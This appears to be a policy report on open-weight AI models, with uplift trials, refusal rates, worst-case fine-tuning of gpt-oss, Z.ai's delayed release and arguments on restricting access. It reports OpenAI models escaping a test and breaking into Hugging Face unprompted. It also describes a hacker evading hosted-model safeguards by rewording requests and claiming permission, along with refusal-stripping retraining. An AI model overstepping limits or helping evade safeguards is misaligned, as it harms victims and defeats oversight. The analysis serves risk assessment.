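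In a smaller trial, Reflection AI compared two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3. It recruited 20 people with no scientific background, assigned ten to each model, and gave them five hours to plan the laboratory work of recreating a dangerous virus. An expert graded each plan on 14 points. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

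Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial cannot show this. It had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped beyond an internet search. Ten people in each group were also too few to tell us much about rare successes, which are the main danger with a weapon that could kill many people. The one high score might reflect an unusually able participant, a series of good answers from Kimi K3, or both. If Beam's refusals hindered its users, an uncensored copy might have helped them more.

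People who already have training may benefit more than beginners. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Experts also have the practical skills that beginners in the laboratory trial lacked, so the same improvement in a written plan could help them more.

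### Hosted and open-weight models

GLM-5.2 had weaker biology safeguards than the leading American models. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than those models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. Part of the gap comes from testing the American models with their companies' external filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any.

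Publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers to these questions less detailed, so someone who uses one to get round a refusal may end up with a worse answer.

CAISI saw some refusals, but SaferAI saw none in its biology tests, probably because SaferAI set tasks that also have peaceful uses, while CAISI chose questions for their sensitivity. According to The Next Web, SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology as well as hacking.

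Open-weight models differ widely in how often they refuse high-risk requests. In Reflection AI's refusal test, the strictest of the 13 models refused 77% of them. Beam refused 65% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 61%, but none of the other ten refused more than 36%. All 13 answered at least 97% of a separate set of harmless biology questions, so the stricter models lost little usefulness by this measure. Developers could evidently train open-weight models to refuse far more often than most do now, though this would mainly affect people who use the models as released.

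The same models know enough that it matters whether they refuse. All 13 scored between 48% and 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens. The comparison score for human experts was 31%, which is above the median for experts who answered questions in their own fields. But even the best model got 39% of the questions wrong, and a beginner could spend weeks acting on a wrong answer.

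Some developers set thresholds for how much help a model may give before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Anthropic was judging its own products, and its decisions do not prove that a beginner could make such a weapon with a model's help, but they show that the company no longer considers help with known weapons a remote possibility.

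Reflection AI uses a different standard from Anthropic. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", largely because Beam adds little to what other open-weight models already offer. That may be true even if those models are dangerous, so the rating does not contradict Anthropic's more cautious judgement about Opus 5.5.

### Trials with and without safeguards

Biology, unlike hacking, has had a direct trial of the same model with and without safeguards. Anthropic ran it in 2024 with Claude 3, and gave a third group only the internet. People who used the version with safeguards did slightly worse than the internet group, while those who used the version without safeguards did slightly better, though by less than the amount Anthropic had decided in advance to treat as significant. The groups were small and the model is now very old, so the trial is weak evidence of how much an uncensored model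 of 2026 would help.

Amazon's study provides a more recent, indirect comparison. After finding that its model improved radiological plans, Amazon trained it further to refuse such requests and updated its outer filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon repeated the test. This is good evidence that safeguards can reduce the help a hosted model gives to non-experts. But because Amazon changed the training and filters together, the result does not show how much protection would remain if somebody downloaded the model and ran it without the filters.

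In the trial where beginners with AI were four times as accurate, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the safeguards. An uncensored model would have helped little more with those questions.

### Cases from the police

In January 2025 a soldier blew up a truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him already public information and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

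If OpenAI's account is right, a search engine could have given him the same facts, and ChatGPT mainly saved him time. He also had years of military experience. The police statement that he used a chatbot does not establish that he would have failed or given up without one.

In a second case, in May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said records from an AI chat program showed that he had researched explosives. Prosecutors accused another man of supplying him with materials. Those materials may have mattered more than anything he read, because nobody can follow instructions for making explosives without the materials they require.

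Neither case involved a known uncensored model. To judge whether a chatbot made a difference, investigators would need to compare its answers with the finished device and the offender's earlier searches, and find out what he already knew. The cases also leave out people who gave up after a chatbot refused or misled them, since police had no attack to investigate.

The evidence about weapons may not apply to drugs. People making drugs also need ingredients, equipment and practical skill, so a chatbot's answer is not enough on its own. But they can start on a small scale, try again after a failure and learn from others already in the trade. These advantages could make AI's advice easier to use, but help from others in the trade would also reduce what an uncensored model adds.

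## How does making a capable model freely available change the risk?

Publishing a model's weights lets more people use it, and the developer can no longer monitor or stop them. How much crime this adds depends on what offenders could already do. The evidence that open-weight models add to hacking is much stronger than it was in 2024, but evidence is still limited for fraud and biological weapons. Developers who compare each new model only with the previous one can overlook a large total increase in risk.

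### The marginal risk framework

The framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published in February 2024, has six steps. They adapted it from threat modelling, the method security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. Identify the threat, including who the offenders are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
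2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence of the marginal risk from open-weight models.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, perhaps with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. The marginal risk was considerable, in their view, for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open-weight image model to a particular person and run it on a phone, and there had already been victims.

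They stress that the six incomplete studies among the seven they reviewed aren't necessarily wrong. Those studies don't show, by themselves, that open-weight models increase the risk, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that the models are safe either.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) calls for the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. The agency thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. NTIA's *Recommendations* propose that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each risk, and intervene if the added risks substantially outweigh the benefits. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

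Even a complete analysis using the framework from Kapoor and colleagues would not settle whether to publish a model. They acknowledge that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers.

### What later evidence changes

The low rating for hacking depended partly on there being no known case of criminals successfully using an open-weight model to find software flaws automatically. There is now at least one such case, in which the offender in the Cisco Talos logs used an uncensored model to find weaknesses in Telegram apps. Britain's NCSC names cheap open models as one cause of the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. Axios reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, though such agents can also run on closed models.

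Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption was reasonable when no open-weight model could build a browser exploit, but it is much less reasonable now that GLM-5.3 can.

It is still unclear how much open-weight models add to what offenders can do with hosted ones. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He showed little skill and edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine violations of its rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted he had permission.

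Uren thinks the same man could now manage with a Qwen model on his own machine. If so, the open-weight model would add almost nothing to his abilities, because the hosted models already did what he wanted. It would mainly remove his providers' chance to catch him.

The 2024 assessment has changed less for written fraud, because ordinary chatbots still do most of what a fraudster needs. For biological weapons, models contain far more relevant knowledge than they did, but no recent trial has compared people using an open-weight model with people using a hosted one and people using neither. This leaves the fourth step of the framework unfinished for the crime that could do the most harm.

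### Which baseline?

How much a free model changes the risk depends on what it is compared with, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 5% of attempts at some crime succeed without AI. A paid criminal service raises the success rate to 6% for its 100 users, who make one attempt each, so it adds one successful crime. A free model raises the rate to 9% for 400 users, who also make one attempt each. They commit 36 successful crimes instead of 20, so the model adds 16. It adds 16 times as many as the paid service because it has four times as many users and raises their success rate by four percentage points instead of one.

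A free model might also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If another 100 people each make one attempt with the same 9% success rate, they commit nine more crimes.

Now suppose the free model's success rate rose from 5% to 9% over four releases, by one percentage point each time. With 400 users, each release adds four crimes. A developer willing to publish any model that adds fewer than five crimes would publish all four, but would refuse to publish a single model that made the whole increase at once, although either way the total is 16 extra crimes.

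The fourth release looks very different depending on what the developer compares it with.

| Baseline for the fourth release | Crimes at the baseline | Crimes with the fourth release | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third free release | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| The paid service, if all 400 people would buy it | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| The paid service, if only 100 of them would buy it | 21 | 36 | 15 |
| No AI | 20 | 36 | 16 |

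The arithmetic is right in every row, but the relevant figure depends on the decision being made. For a developer deciding whether to publish the fourth model, it is four, because nobody can withdraw the first three. It is lower if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. For a government deciding whether to regulate a whole series of releases before it starts, the relevant figure is 16.

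The two middle rows show that a paid, closed service is a fair baseline only for people who would actually use it. NTIA includes closed models among the technologies it compares with open-weight ones, and Kapoor and colleagues add that an analyst should check how well a closed model's safeguards work. They hardly worked against the hacker in Addis Ababa, so a hosted model was a realistic alternative in that case, but it was not one for somebody who gives up after two refusals.

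One remedy is to report, for each release, both how much risk it adds beyond the previous release and how much all the releases together have changed the risk since a fixed date. Another is an absolute limit on danger, above which developers don't publish a model whatever their competitors have done. This limit would stop the series in the example. But a developer who kept to it alone would lose users to competitors and prevent few crimes, so it works only if most leading developers accept it.

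The example also leaves out improvements in defence. If defenders used the same four models to fix flaws, and this lowered everyone's success rate by four percentage points, the 400 users' total would fall back to 20 crimes.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the choice of baseline in 2025, when deciding whether to publish gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether criminals could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards making known biological threats.

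Developers had usually tested only how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make such a model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had expertise in AI and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

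The team first trained a version that almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. It then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another at hacking, using 264 puzzles from security contests. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

Wallace and colleagues compared them with three leading open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. They used o3 to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model, so for the biology tests they used a version without refusals.

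In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but it fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released.

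Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this more to general weaknesses than to a lack of hacking knowledge, since the model wasted time on slow commands and gave up too early on promising approaches.

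OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. The company published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues judged that it added only a small risk.

The test probably overstated the danger of gpt-oss relative to other open-weight models, because the team retrained only gpt-oss. On the other hand, the team had limited training data and measured test scores, not what an offender could do with the answers.

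In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel mainly object to the standard OpenAI used. They call its comparison with existing models a "moving target" and object that the company made the decision under its own rules, without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any one of them being a clear jump, as in the invented example.

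The hacking result has also become a poor guide to other models. GLM-5.3 improved greatly on GLM-5.2 through further training alone. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit building, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, up from 29 for GLM-5.2, according to Z.ai's model card.

This shows that the reliability of a worst-case test depends on how well the testers train the model. Somebody with better data or a bigger budget may later get much more out of the same weights. It does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about gpt-oss, which was a weaker model, and Z.ai may have put in far more effort than OpenAI's imagined attacker could.

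### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company intended. Z.ai wrote in the model card that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Before releasing the weights, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick.

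Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss to help decide whether to publish it. Z.ai announced from the start that it would publish GLM-5.3 after about two weeks, so its tests were more likely to change the safeguards than the decision to publish. The GLM-5.3 model card gives capability scores but reports no tests of versions deliberately made harmful, although Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI recommends such tests.

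Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limit with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

A short delay can still do some good if defenders use it to find and fix flaws, because a fixed flaw stays fixed whichever model an attacker uses. eWeek reports that Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and Axios reports that more than 1,000 of them were critical or high-risk. These are the company's own figures for its GLM models as a whole, so they do not show what the two-week delay achieved. After a flaw is found, the people who maintain the software, many of them volunteers, must still check the report and write a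 fix, and users must then install it.

Hugging Face's page for Z.ai's model showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed copies and three retrained versions. By then, there were far too many copies for Z.ai to take the model back.

### Control, privacy and competition

A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than an open-weight one. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. This cut off many legitimate users, but no order could have withdrawn GLM-5.3 after 28 August.

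When a capable model is freely available, its provider can no longer monitor how people use it, which may matter as much as losing control over that use. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers who used hosted models risked exposing their methods and targets, because the provider kept records. Saxe believes fear of exposure limited their use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model they could run privately.

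The known cases support this only in part. Many offenders used hosted models anyway, and the hacker in Addis Ababa used one for more than 1,000 sessions. But he was careless, and so were most of the people whose logs Cisco Talos found. More careful offenders may well have avoided hosted models, and they gain the most from a private one.

Some monitoring remains after a developer publishes a model's weights. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has, so many people will use it through a company that hosts it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such companies know which models they are running and could work with developers to limit misuse. But Saxe expects criminals to set up their own hosting services, which would have no reason to report anyone.

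Defenders gain from wider access too. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems without any instruction from OpenAI's staff. When Hugging Face investigated in July 2026, safeguards meant to stop attackers kept leading American models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

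The case is a good argument for giving defenders a model that does not refuse their requests, but a weaker one for giving it to everyone, because a provider could host a less restricted model for verified defenders. Open weights help most when defenders cannot get verified, for example when a small organisation does not qualify or has no time to apply during an attack.

Privacy is harder to provide without making the model freely available. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to an AI company, and a business that has suffered a break-in does not have to share the stolen files with one. Offenders get the same privacy, and there is no obvious way to offer it only to legitimate users.

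Open weights also put pressure on prices. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index of ability at $0.68 a task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers the clearest argument for open models to be that they keep power from concentrating in a few hands, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Kapoor and colleagues make the related point that open weights let more people decide what a model may do.

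These benefits are about as poorly measured as the risks. Kapoor and colleagues describe the economic gains as largely undocumented and doubt that open weights do much to reduce concentration among AI chip makers. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but this covers ordinary software, and the essay suggests only that open-weight AI may have similar effects.

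### The case for restricting or staging releases

The best argument for caution is that a developer who publishes a dangerous model too early can do nothing about it afterwards. If a developer instead waits six months for no good reason, users lose six months of access, but the model can still be published. NTIA, which opposed restrictions in 2024, accepted that they are most effective before any open-weight model has the capability in question.

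Staged release is a milder option than a ban. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers meet stricter conditions before publishing more advanced models, and that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes. Most open-weight models would stay freely available, which would preserve much of their value for privacy and competition. The case for these limits is strongest in biology, where a single successful attack could kill many people, so even one extra success among hundreds of thousands of users might be too many.

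The main difficulty in restricting open-weight models is getting everyone to take part. Several of the most capable ones are Chinese, so an American restriction would not have stopped GLM-5.3. NTIA warned that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) finds the Chinese government undecided. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source but also for security and control.

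The United States was not moving towards restrictions either. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that a planned voluntary review of advanced models would leave out open ones. Perrigo describes a letter from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others against a ban on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it later, but Anthropic did not. Some of these positions match the companies' commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

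There is some hope of an agreement, because few companies can build a model as strong as GLM-5.3, and a rule would need to cover only those companies. Z.ai's delay shows that a leading Chinese developer will accept at least a short period of restricted access. But a limit based on a model's abilities at release would not cover what people can train it to do later. If Z.ai could turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 with further training, another well-funded group might have done something similar with the published weights.

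### The case for openness with stronger defences

Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk, and to put more effort into fixing weak systems than into restricting models. Saxe goes further and would give the most capable closed models to far more defenders, even if some attackers got access too.

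Improving security does not depend on foreign governments or on every developer's restraint. A company that closes a security hole is protected from attackers who would use that hole, whether they have an open-weight model, a jailbroken chatbot, a stolen account or no AI at all. Withholding one model leaves attackers with the other options. The NCSC's view that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen strongly supports this argument.

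But many organisations still don't follow good security practices they have known about for decades. A free model can find an old server's flaws, but somebody has to take the server offline and repair it, a delay that attackers don't face. Dozens of companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to build open-source tools for defence, which may help firms with staff to use them more than firms without.

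The argument is also weaker outside hacking. No software update can stop people from trusting a friendly stranger, so defences against fraud have to work through banks, phone companies and messaging services. For weapons, NTIA suggests controls on physical materials, and Özcan and colleagues want stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would hinder an offender whichever model he used, but they take time to set up and have to work almost every time.

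Withholding a model's weights prevents little crime if equally capable weights are already public, and effort spent on defences will then do more good. If the model would be the first with its capabilities that anyone can download, delaying its release could help a great deal, provided that somebody uses the time to improve defences.

### Does the lag give defenders usable time?

The "policymaking runway" is NTIA's term for the time between a new ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. Closed models give early warning of what anyone will soon be able to download. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* records that organisations answering NTIA's request for comments in 2024 mostly put this gap at between six and eighteen months. For hacking, most estimates from 2026 are between four and seven months.

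Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. That was enough time for some defenders, such as a browser maker with skilled staff and automatic updates, to find and fix many flaws. Defenders outside the programme did not get this head start.

Installing the fixes takes longer than writing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders get a five-month lead and spend two months finding flaws and one month fixing them. That leaves two months for installing the fixes. If half of the machines that are still vulnerable get them each month, a quarter remain vulnerable when the open-weight model appears. An extra two weeks, like Z.ai's delay, would cut that to about 18%. A short delay therefore helps, but only if defenders already have the fixes ready.

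Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had the update, which shows how little time may remain. The attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 used well-known weaknesses, so the victims did not need early warning of them from a closed model.

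Nobody knows in advance how long the lag will be. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes Kimi K3's weak exploit results as a sign that alarm about open-weight models might be exaggerated, but Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 soon made those results much less reassuring. The lag may depend on how widely companies offer their closed models. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios, though Z.ai did not respond to the claim. If they are right, open-weight developers can start using a closed model to catch up as soon as the public can use it.

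A lag of four to seven months is too short for most governments to notice a danger, debate it and pass a law. NTIA's plan allows for this by pairing each threshold with possible responses before any model crosses it, so officials would not have to start from nothing. Biological defences such as new vaccines and reliable DNA screening can take years, so work on them can't wait until the danger appears in a closed model.
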